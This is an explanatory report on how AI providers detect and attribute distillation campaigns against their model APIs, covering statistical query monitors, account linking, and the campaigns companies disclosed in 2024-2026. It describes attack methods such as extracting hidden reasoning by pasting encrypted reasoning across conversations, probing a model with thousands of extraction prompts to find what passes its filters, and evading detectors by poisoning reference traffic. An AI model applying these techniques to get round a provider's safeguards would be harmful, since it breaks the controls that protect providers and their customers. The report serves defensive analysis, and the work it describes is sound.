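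In symbols, for a window of *m* queries *x* and a past batch of *n* queries *y*:

MMD² = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ÷ *m*(*m* − 1) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1) − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ÷ *mn*

The first two sums leave out the comparison of a query with itself. The function *k* measures similarity, equaling 1 for identical embeddings and falling towards 0 as they move apart. Liu and colleagues average four versions of *k* that fall at different rates, so the result doesn't depend too heavily on any one rate.

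Here is the calculation for three windows with made-up similarities:

| Window | Within the window | Within the past batch | Between the two | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Entirely copying | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 10% copying, 90% ordinary | 0.293 | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.003 |

The copier's queries resemble each other more than ordinary queries do and resemble past traffic less, and both differences raise the MMD² score. But the score is proportional to the square of the copier's share of the window. When 10% of the queries are the copier's, the score is a hundredth of what it would be if they all were, and at 5% it is a four-hundredth.

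Two batches of honest traffic also differ slightly by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues score 1,000 pairs of past batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. Setting it this way requires no examples of attacks, which helps because a provider rarely knows in advance what a copier will ask.

A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally give about 5% false positives. The detector has a much lower rate because it compares each new window with 20 past batches and averages the scores, which removes much of the chance variation. With only one past batch, the rate was 5.3%.

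### How well the detector performed

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of datasets. Each pair combined queries from a published extraction attack with normal queries for the kind of model under attack. They put 1,500 queries in each window, varied the attacker's share, and ran every test with three random seeds. For comparison, they adapted six other methods to the same windows. The table shows the averages. The Mahalanobis method measures distance from the centre of normal traffic, and pseudo-energy measures distance from clusters of normal queries. DATE is a model trained to detect unusual text, and CAP measures how broad a range the queries cover.

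| Method | False positives | Detected at 5% attack | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
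| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD has by far the fewest false positives. Only the Mahalanobis method ever beats it, at a 5% attack share, but that method also flags about one in seven windows of honest queries.

The pairs varied widely around the 59.0% average. At a 5% attack share, MMD detected every attack window in two of the fourteen pairs and only 4% in two others. The two hardest pairs compared queries derived from Wikipedia with questions from SQuAD and BoolQ, which are also based largely on Wikipedia. Detection therefore depends heavily on how much the copier's topics differ from the customers'.

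Detection also depends on window size. In a separate test on five of the pairs, when 10% of the queries came from the attacker, the detection rate rose from 4.8% with windows of 100 queries to 93.6% with windows of 1,500. Windows in which at least half the queries came from the attacker were easy to detect at every size.

The choice of embedding model made less difference. Across five models, false positives stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, and detection at a 5% attack share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%. The full procedure took about 1.3 seconds per window in a timed run.

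Attackers may also change their queries to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of one attack that did this. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% for one version and 78% for the other, but remained at 100% from a 10% share upwards. The changes also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues tested this on only one task, and say that a more determined attacker could do better.

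The detector is much more vulnerable if past traffic already contains copying. The next table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues added attack queries to that traffic and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in past traffic | False positives | Detected at 5% attack | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
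| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0% |

When past traffic contains 10% copying, a window with no copying looks stranger than one with 10%, which looks normal. A provider that switches on such a detector after copying has already begun could have this problem without knowing it. To avoid it, the provider would need a set of past queries from customers it has good reason to trust.

### Extraction or an unusual subject

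The MMD calculation measures whether a window of queries differs from past traffic, not what anyone does with the answers. The datasets in the test made that difference fairly easy to find. One pair used film reviews as the normal queries and encyclopaedia text for the attacker's. Another used SQuAD questions as the normal queries and SQuAD prompts wrapped in a template as the attacker's. The detector found the second attack every time, even at a 5% share, but it may have been detecting mainly the template.

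The test conditions also favoured a low false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues split each set of normal queries at random, using 80% as past traffic and the rest to test for false alarms, so both parts had the same mix of subjects. In a real service, next week's traffic may differ from last week's because of an election, an exam season or a new customer.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested MMD on traffic that changes over time. Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar then planted campaigns of 50 accounts, none of which sent more queries than a typical user, and used earlier weeks of traffic to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false alarm rate. The table compares MMD with Khilar's own detector, which profiles each account's subjects and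 looks for a group of accounts that depart from recent traffic together.

| What the 50 accounts asked | Weeks detected by MMD | Weeks detected by Khilar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 60% | 93% |
| Generated coding problems | 32% | 62% |
| Real prompts on a narrow range of subjects | 27% | 12% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Random real prompts | 1% | 1% |
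| No campaign (false alarms) | 11.6% | 0.7% |

MMD raised false alarms at almost 12 times the rate Khilar had allowed for, and it hardly ever detected a broad campaign. WildChat contains consumer chat, so results could be better or worse on business traffic through an API. But the WildChat results are a better guide to a live service than the 0.3% from randomly divided datasets.

Khilar also found that the new method doesn't distinguish extraction from legitimate use. When a group of 3 or 10 accounts ran a standard set of school maths questions, as an honest team might do to evaluate a model, the method raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, about as often as it had for real copying campaigns. It also flagged questions written by people more often than generated ones, although Khilar had designed it with generated data in mind.

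A better detector could not remove this problem entirely. If an honest group of accounts sometimes sends exactly the kind of queries that a copier would, any alarm that catches the copier will catch the honest group too. Khilar puts a limit on this:

highest possible detection rate = false-alarm rate allowed ÷ chance that such an honest group appears in a given week

In some weeks, a group of ordinary users may send the same queries as an extraction campaign. If this happens in 5% of weeks and the provider allows false alarms in only 1%, a detector that uses only the queries can flag this pattern at most one time in five, so it can find at most 20% of these campaigns. The hardest case is a reseller that passes on real users' requests and keeps the answers for training, since its queries may be the same as ordinary ones.

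A new product feature can look like copying for the same reason. Suppose the insurer launches a tool that turns surveyors' notes into letters, and a quarter of its prompts now share a new template. An MMD detector monitoring the insurer's account would probably flag every window, as it did when attacks made up 25% of the traffic. The provider could add the new prompts to the past traffic it uses as a reference and recalculate the threshold, but this would contaminate the reference if the prompts came from a copier. OWASP recommends recording changes to prompts and model versions alongside the log. The insurer can check that record immediately, but the provider has to ask the insurer what changed.

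### When 24,000 accounts share the work

The campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 averaged about 667 exchanges per account, less than half of a 1,500-query window. A smaller window might still work if nearly all its queries came from the copier. But Liu and colleagues drew their windows of honest queries at random from a whole dataset, and no single user's queries look like such a sample. A tax adviser's 667 queries would nearly all concern tax, so they might differ from the service's average traffic as much as a copier's would. The provider could instead compare the adviser's queries with their earlier ones, but a new account has no earlier queries.

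Khilar's results confirm that judging accounts one by one doesn't work here. The planted accounts sent about 33 queries each per week, and the per-account detectors caught the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. Khilar also gives volumes for two campaigns that providers reported later. Accounts in one sent several hundred requests a day each, enough to fill a 1,500-query window within a few days. Accounts in the other sent about six a day each and would take about eight months to fill the same window.

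At the other extreme, the provider could test all of the service's traffic together instead of separating it by account. Suppose the 16 million exchanges took place over 100 days in a service that handles 100 million requests a day. The campaign would then make up 0.16% of the traffic, or two or three queries in an average window of 1,500. Because the MMD score scales with the square of this share, the signal would be about 2.6 millionths of the signal from a window containing only extraction queries.

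A larger window helps, because the chance variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion as the window grows. If the copier's share of queries is halved, the provider therefore needs about four times as many queries to detect it equally well. To detect a 0.16% share as well as the detector did a 10% share, the provider would need windows of around six million queries, nearly an hour and a half of this service's traffic. Ordinary changes in traffic over that time, such as those from offices opening in another time zone, would be far larger than the signal.

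Group detectors have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. In Khilar's main tests, the campaign supplied between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a window. When it supplied 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms near 1% and still caught most campaigns. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would supply 0.05%.

The copier's requests may also be a minority within each account. According to Anthropic, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), one proxy network (a service that resells access through its own accounts) ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other traffic. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. Even if a provider correctly combined all the network's accounts, the window would still contain both kinds of request.

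### Linking accounts

Three accounts with 667 queries each would fill a window of 1,500 queries, but only if the provider knew that the three belonged together. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns it found using internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns across accounts. Each kind of link can have an innocent explanation.

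| Link | What the accounts share | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A card or billing name | A company pays for its employees' accounts |
| Network | An internet address or device | Students use the same university network |
| Timing | Requests that fit around each other | A company divides one job among several API keys |
| Prompts | A template or a narrow subject | A class has the same homework |

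Timing can connect accounts even if their prompts have nothing in common. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of a program with eight workers that share 40 accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the whole answer, then sends its next request, often through a different account. Any one account is busy at some moments and idle at others, but the number of busy accounts stays close to eight. If 40 unrelated people were using those accounts, the number would go up and down much more. The following ratio measures the difference:

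*R* = variance of the total number of requests in progress ÷ sum of the variances for the separate accounts

For unrelated accounts, *R* is about 1. If each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time and chooses accounts at random, *R* is about 0.2.

This works best once the provider already has some suspects. Khilar assumed that another alarm had identified 20% of a campaign's accounts, then used timing to rank all other accounts by how well they fitted the campaign. For several common ways of dividing the work, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time within 20 minutes. The tests covered 742 accounts on a live system and up to 3,069 real accounts from the log of a commercial service. Other divisions were harder to trace, and for one the ranking was no better than chance.

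A provider can use prompts in a similar way to extend a list of suspects. In the WildChat study, Khilar began with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered 96% to 100% of them by finding others whose prompt topics differed from normal traffic in the same direction. This assumes that the provider knows the campaign's size and has an ideal threshold, so in practice the provider would find fewer accounts.

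A provider can also run an experiment to test whether two accounts are linked. In the timing study, Khilar held back the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If the next requests from another account come late only after delayed answers, the same program is probably using both accounts. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how likely such a pattern is to occur by chance. The delays added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer, and Khilar recommends applying them only to accounts already under suspicion.

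### The cost of a wrong link

Even a correct link may lead to the wrong conclusion. One of Khilar's test groups was a legitimate company that spread a queue of jobs over ten of its own keys. Timing identified its accounts almost perfectly, and they looked exactly like a campaign. If the provider closed all ten, it would stop the company's work over something that may be allowed. The account holder's name and contract would be more useful than further analysis of the traffic.

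Links can also connect unrelated accounts. In one of the timing tests, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the group contained, and 28% of them were unrelated to it. The number of possible mistakes also grows quickly with the size of the service. Among 100,000 accounts there are about five billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a million would create about 5,000 false links. These links can form chains. If one account shares a network with a second, and the second shares a card with a third, a program that follows every link will treat all three as one customer.

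Wrongly linking accounts also weakens detection. If ten copying accounts are grouped with 90 honest ones of similar volume, the copier's share of the group's traffic falls to 10%. The honest customers also come under suspicion whenever the group's traffic triggers an alarm.

Slowing down a suspicious group is gentler than closing its accounts, and it can also serve as a test. In simulations for the WildChat study, Khilar slowed down flagged groups at random times and checked whether their work moved to other accounts. The test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. A test with twelve weekly periods also takes about three months.

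Diao and colleagues propose a defence that works without linking accounts. A model's answers depend partly on random choices, and the provider can coordinate these so that similar prompts from different accounts get related answers. A person with one account would notice no difference. A copier with 100 accounts would collect less varied data, and in experiments the student models trained on such data performed worse. The method doesn't identify who is copying.

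### What logged outputs add

PRADA uses the category that the model assigns to each image, and Khilar's timing method needs the time each answer finished. The MMD detector and Khilar's group detector use only the prompts. Liu and colleagues mention that a real deployment could add response information, but they did not test this.

The simplest addition is the amount of text an account received. A copier who sends 667 requests gets 667 words if each answer is one word, but more than three million tokens of training material if each answer is 5,000 tokens long. The provider can calculate this from token counts without storing any text. But a low count doesn't rule out copying, because short answers such as grades can also be valuable to a copier.

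Reading the answers could help a reviewer explain an alarm. If the insurer's new template produces letters to policyholders, it is probably a product feature. If it produces long worked solutions to maths problems, the provider has reason to ask why an insurer wants them. The provider could also estimate how much a stand-in student model would learn from the answers, as Allouah and colleagues do. None of these checks would distinguish someone copying the model from an honest team running a benchmark.

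Stored answers become more useful if the provider later gets access to a model it suspects of being a copy. Diao and colleagues describe earlier research on watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider puts into its model's wording. A student model trained on watermarked text keeps detectable traces of the pattern, even if only a small part of its training data was watermarked. These traces are evidence that somebody trained on the outputs, which no pattern of queries can provide, but they appear only after the copying has happened. If the suspected copy also repeats some long answers word for word, the provider could search its output log for them and identify the accounts that received them.

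## What providers detected in the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

American AI companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission. The companies have not published the logs behind these accusations, so outsiders can't check a flagged request or work out how many campaigns went undetected. But their disclosures describe how big the known campaigns were, how some of them were detected, and how the companies responded.

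### The known campaigns

In the earliest case, Microsoft researchers noticed suspected extraction through OpenAI's API in 2024 and linked it to DeepSeek, according to Just Security, an online journal on national security law. OpenAI later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

In February 2026, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google said its systems recognised the campaign while it was under way by its prompts, which pressed Gemini to write out its full reasoning.

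Later that month, Anthropic made the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax described earlier. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It gave no start dates, so its account doesn't show how long the campaigns ran before it noticed them, but it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

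Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains a second set of accusations. The table shows the five companies for which Anthropic reported the number of exchanges.

| Accused company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
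| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. Copying may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. The table shows the periods over which Anthropic counted, and a campaign could have started earlier.

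Detecting a campaign didn't always end it. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second group. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba in late June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, but Anthropic's count for Alibaba runs into July.

The clearest timeline comes from OpenAI, as reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The first suspicious activity dates from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI may have noticed the campaign at any point in those roughly four weeks, because investigators often find the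 first requests only by searching back through the log.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its checks on new sign-ups, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that had made the campaign possible.

### What the text of the requests revealed

The 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four prompts each over the two days. No limit on volume would have caught them, but their requests were very unusual. OpenAI's API gave users hidden reasoning in encrypted form so that the model could continue its work later. The copiers pasted this encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model to decode it and write it out. An honest customer would rarely need to do this, so even a single request is strong evidence of copying.

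According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign also added the same prompt to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. An investigator who finds this prompt in one request can find the other requests by searching the log for the same text, unless the copier changes the wording.

Campaigns that collect ordinary answers are harder to recognise. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

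Copiers can also use a provider's responses to learn what its filters miss. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory later used the ones that worked in a larger attack. A provider that studied only the requests it had blocked would have missed the techniques used in that attack.

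The log may also show what a copier did with the answers, which a provider normally can't see. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured. Such conversations would be much better evidence of purpose than any pattern of queries, though a more careful copier would use a different model for this work.

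The text is least helpful when the prompts come from real users. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. This is close to the hardest case Khilar describes, in which a reseller's queries look the same as ordinary ones. Anthropic doesn't explain how it recognised the forwarded requests, but their subjects alone would probably not have been enough.

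### Accounts, payments and reports from others

Metadata and payment records were more useful for connecting accounts and identifying their users. In February, Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts in the DeepSeek campaign to particular researchers. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans.

Copiers try to break these connections. The accounts in Alibaba's first group used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. Moonshot's earlier campaign used several account types and routes to Claude, which made it harder to recognise as one operation.

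At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person could keep this up by typing, though a company's software easily could. A provider would have reason to investigate because so many supposedly unrelated customers were all running software at that rate.

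The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommend several checks of this kind in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They advise providers to compare what each customer pays for with how much it uses, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company. A provider can run these checks without reading any prompts. But the agencies warn that some copiers go through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and automatically hide information about their users.

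Another company may have evidence that a provider lacks. In February, other AI companies confirmed some of Anthropic's findings because they had seen the same people behaving the same way on their own services. According to Anthropic, Zhipu later collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American laboratory's model and asked Claude to grade them. The other laboratory's log would contain the solutions and Anthropic's would contain the grades, so neither would show the whole campaign.

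The companies haven't published how many campaigns each kind of evidence would have found by itself. In the cases they describe, the text mostly showed that someone was collecting training material, while the other records connected the accounts and pointed to a particular organisation.

### Who was responsible?

A provider can correctly detect a campaign but misidentify who ran it. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic treats detection and attribution as separate steps and promises to name those responsible only "where the evidence allows".

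OpenAI's disclosure gives much more evidence of the campaign than of who ran it. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The company told Johnson it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

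The method wouldn't be enough to identify Moonshot, because Anthropic says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same trick of moving protected reasoning between conversations against Claude. A shared network of accounts wouldn't be enough either, because some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Personal details are stronger evidence. In February, Anthropic said that request metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A reseller could have supplied false details, but it would have had little reason to choose these people. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it hasn't published the metadata or said how often such judgements are wrong.

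A company can also train on answers it never requested. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them through services those people used to access Claude. Even if Anthropic had closed every such service, it might not have found any traffic from SenseTime's purchases.

China disputes the accusations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a White House memo accused China of a deliberate campaign involving tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The Chinese embassy rejected that charge. After the three agencies published their advisory on 8 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry also argued that distillation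 is a neutral and widely used technique, which is true but doesn't address the alleged use of fraudulent accounts.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it used its February disclosure to argue for them. It claimed that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress doesn't prove the restrictions have failed, because that progress depends in significant part on what the laboratories extract from American models. But Anthropic also loses money when it turns away copiers, who are paying customers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic has given up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens.

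Several companies have now described large campaigns that used similar methods, so it is hard to believe that the companies invented these campaigns. The case against any particular laboratory is weaker, because the public has to trust the accuser's interpretation of private records. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Moonshot, which gives that accusation some support. But AI companies share information about these attacks, so the two may not have reached their conclusions independently.

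Smaller customers may struggle to defend themselves against a distillation charge. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous post of 24 November on the technology forum Hacker News. The writer said that their company trained no models, but that Anthropic had accused it of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer thought the cause might be automatic tests that ran whenever the company changed its AI settings.

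None of this is confirmed. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. But the explanation is plausible, because Khilar's detector flagged groups running a standard set of test questions about as often as it flagged real campaigns. A company also probably couldn't prove within a day that it had never trained a model on the answers.

### Checking the advisory's list of models

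The advisory covers six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. For several of them, the agencies list the American models the company copied and the Chinese models it trained. Anyone can check these lists against the models' release dates.

According to NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Ten of the twelve are easy to date:

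| American model on the list | Release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. They may be GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

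The original V3 and R1 therefore can't have learned from most of the models on the list. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, and the agencies may have meant to include them. That would explain many of the entries, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released well after the middle of 2025. Either the dates are wrong, or the list combines several campaigns and several versions of DeepSeek's models.

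The agencies' account of MiniMax has a similar problem. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax copied to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Again, the agencies may have meant a later version of M2.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without a fraudulent account, and OpenAI's output log would have no record of it. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

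These problems make the lists poor evidence about which model learned from which, but they don't disprove the accusation that DeepSeek and the others copied American models. A reader can't tell whether the accusation is true without the records the agencies used.

### What Anthropic reported in October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic published the estimate mentioned earlier, that its new defences had reduced the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific version, in which "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. This figure covers the hidden reasoning that copiers obtained and gives little indication of how many ordinary answers they collected. The range is also wide, since a 90% reduction would leave copiers with ten times as much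 as a 99% reduction.

许 describes three main changes. First, customers who opened API accounts after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. Copiers had made such edits to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can reuse the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced in response. Second, a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Third, accounts that keep trying face stricter limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

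Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of innocent requests it blocks, below 0.1%. This is good for honest customers, but it doesn't measure what share of real attempts the classifier catches, since a classifier that blocked nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero. The figure also covers only the blocking of individual requests, so it doesn't measure how often Anthropic wrongly accuses a customer, which is what the writer on Hacker News complained about.

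Anthropic also says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, a copier could still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours. That is a lot of training data, but a small fraction of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted.

The number of bans is harder to interpret because a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, so tens of thousands of bans might correspond to only a few networks. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

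Anthropic also published these results only six weeks after the cut-off date for new API accounts, and says its new measures have not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat them. The estimate therefore mainly shows how well the defences worked against copiers who had little time to adapt.

### Why detected extraction can fall faster than extraction

A provider can count only the extraction it recognises. To estimate the real amount, it would have to divide that count by the share it recognises:

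real extraction = detected extraction ÷ share detected

Suppose a provider detects 800 million tokens of extracted reasoning in one month. It then introduces new defences, and in a later month it detects 20 million, a fall of 97.5%. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | Before | After, if copiers use the same methods | After, if copiers find new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens detected | 800 million | 20 million | 20 million |
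| Share detected | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Tokens really extracted | 1,000 million | 25 million | 400 million |
| Real fall | | 97.5% | 60% |

The provider's own figures would be the same in both cases, so it can't tell them apart without another way to estimate the share it detects.

One way is for a provider to attack its own model, since its testers know how many attempts they made. OpenAI did this in its test of reasoning extraction, described earlier. The result doesn't depend on recognising outsiders' attacks, but it covers only the methods the testers tried.

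Copiers may also switch to sources the provider isn't measuring. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged both to be less protected, and so Zhipu still got training data. A copier can also buy transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime did, or collect Claude's summaries and answers instead of its full reasoning. Student models trained on summaries still did well in Anthropic's own experiment, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning may reduce what the copier's model learns by much less.

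### Testing the suspected student

The provider could get further evidence from the suspected copy. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but a model that calls itself Claude may have learned this from conversations that people posted online. A similar style is also weak evidence, since laboratories train on much of the same public text.

The tester needs to be sure which model is answering. If Moonshot sometimes passed its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic claims, a tester who used Moonshot's service might have been talking to Claude. The answers would then match Claude's extremely well because the requests were forwarded, not because Moonshot's model was trained on Claude's outputs. Downloading the suspected model and running it on the tester's own machine is safer, and this is possible for open models such as Kimi.

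A downloaded model also gives the tester the probability of every token, which allows a more precise test. The provider could carry it out as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 prompts from the suspected accounts, along with the answers the provider sent.
2. Use the same version of the teacher, with the same settings, to write a second answer to each prompt, and keep these answers private.
3. Measure which of the two answers the suspected student considers more likely.

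If the student never trained on the answers that the provider sent, it should favour the sent answer in about 500 of the 1,000 pairs, give or take 16 or so. A result of 560 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The test works even if the student and teacher learned from the same web pages, because both answers in each pair come from the same teacher.

The provider can use this test only if it kept the full answers and can still run the old version of its model. A negative result wouldn't prove that the laboratory didn't train on the answers, because the laboratory may have weakened the evidence by rewriting them, as Zhipu did when it cleaned up captured reasoning, or by using only a few of them.

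A positive result would be good evidence that the student learned from answers sent to those accounts, which the requests alone can't prove. It wouldn't show who opened the accounts, since the laboratory might have bought the answers from a reseller. Anthropic's February and September reports don't describe such a test, although the September report says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three named versions of its Qwen model. If Anthropic published a test of this kind for a model that anyone can download, along with the prompts and both sets of answers, other researchers could repeat the measurement, though they would still have to trust Anthropic's record of which answers it sent.

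## How log volume limits detection

The known distillation campaigns took place among a large volume of ordinary traffic. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's model APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 46 trillion a day. Earlier in the year, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its own APIs, or about 22 trillion a day.

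Most alerts concern a whole output, so counting messages is more useful here than counting tokens. In August 2025, ChatGPT users were sending over 3 billion messages a day, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*. By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the research firm Sacra. If users still sent as many messages each, the total would now exceed 5 billion a day. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

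### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue from such numbers that nobody can find leaks or theft in a large output log:

1. People can read almost none of the log, so programs have to search it.
2. Programs make mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of outputs.
3. Real leaks and thefts are rare.
4. Most alerts are therefore false, and reviewers will lose the real ones among them.

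Suppose a service produces 3 billion outputs a day and 300 of them are leaks, a base rate of one in 10 million. A program checks every output, flags 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent outputs. It would find 270 leaks and raise about 3 million false alarms. Its precision would be 0.009%, so a reviewer would open about 11,000 false alarms for every real leak.

The obvious remedy is to check the flagged outputs again. The table shows the results if each further check has the same error rates as the first.

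| Checks | Leaks still flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
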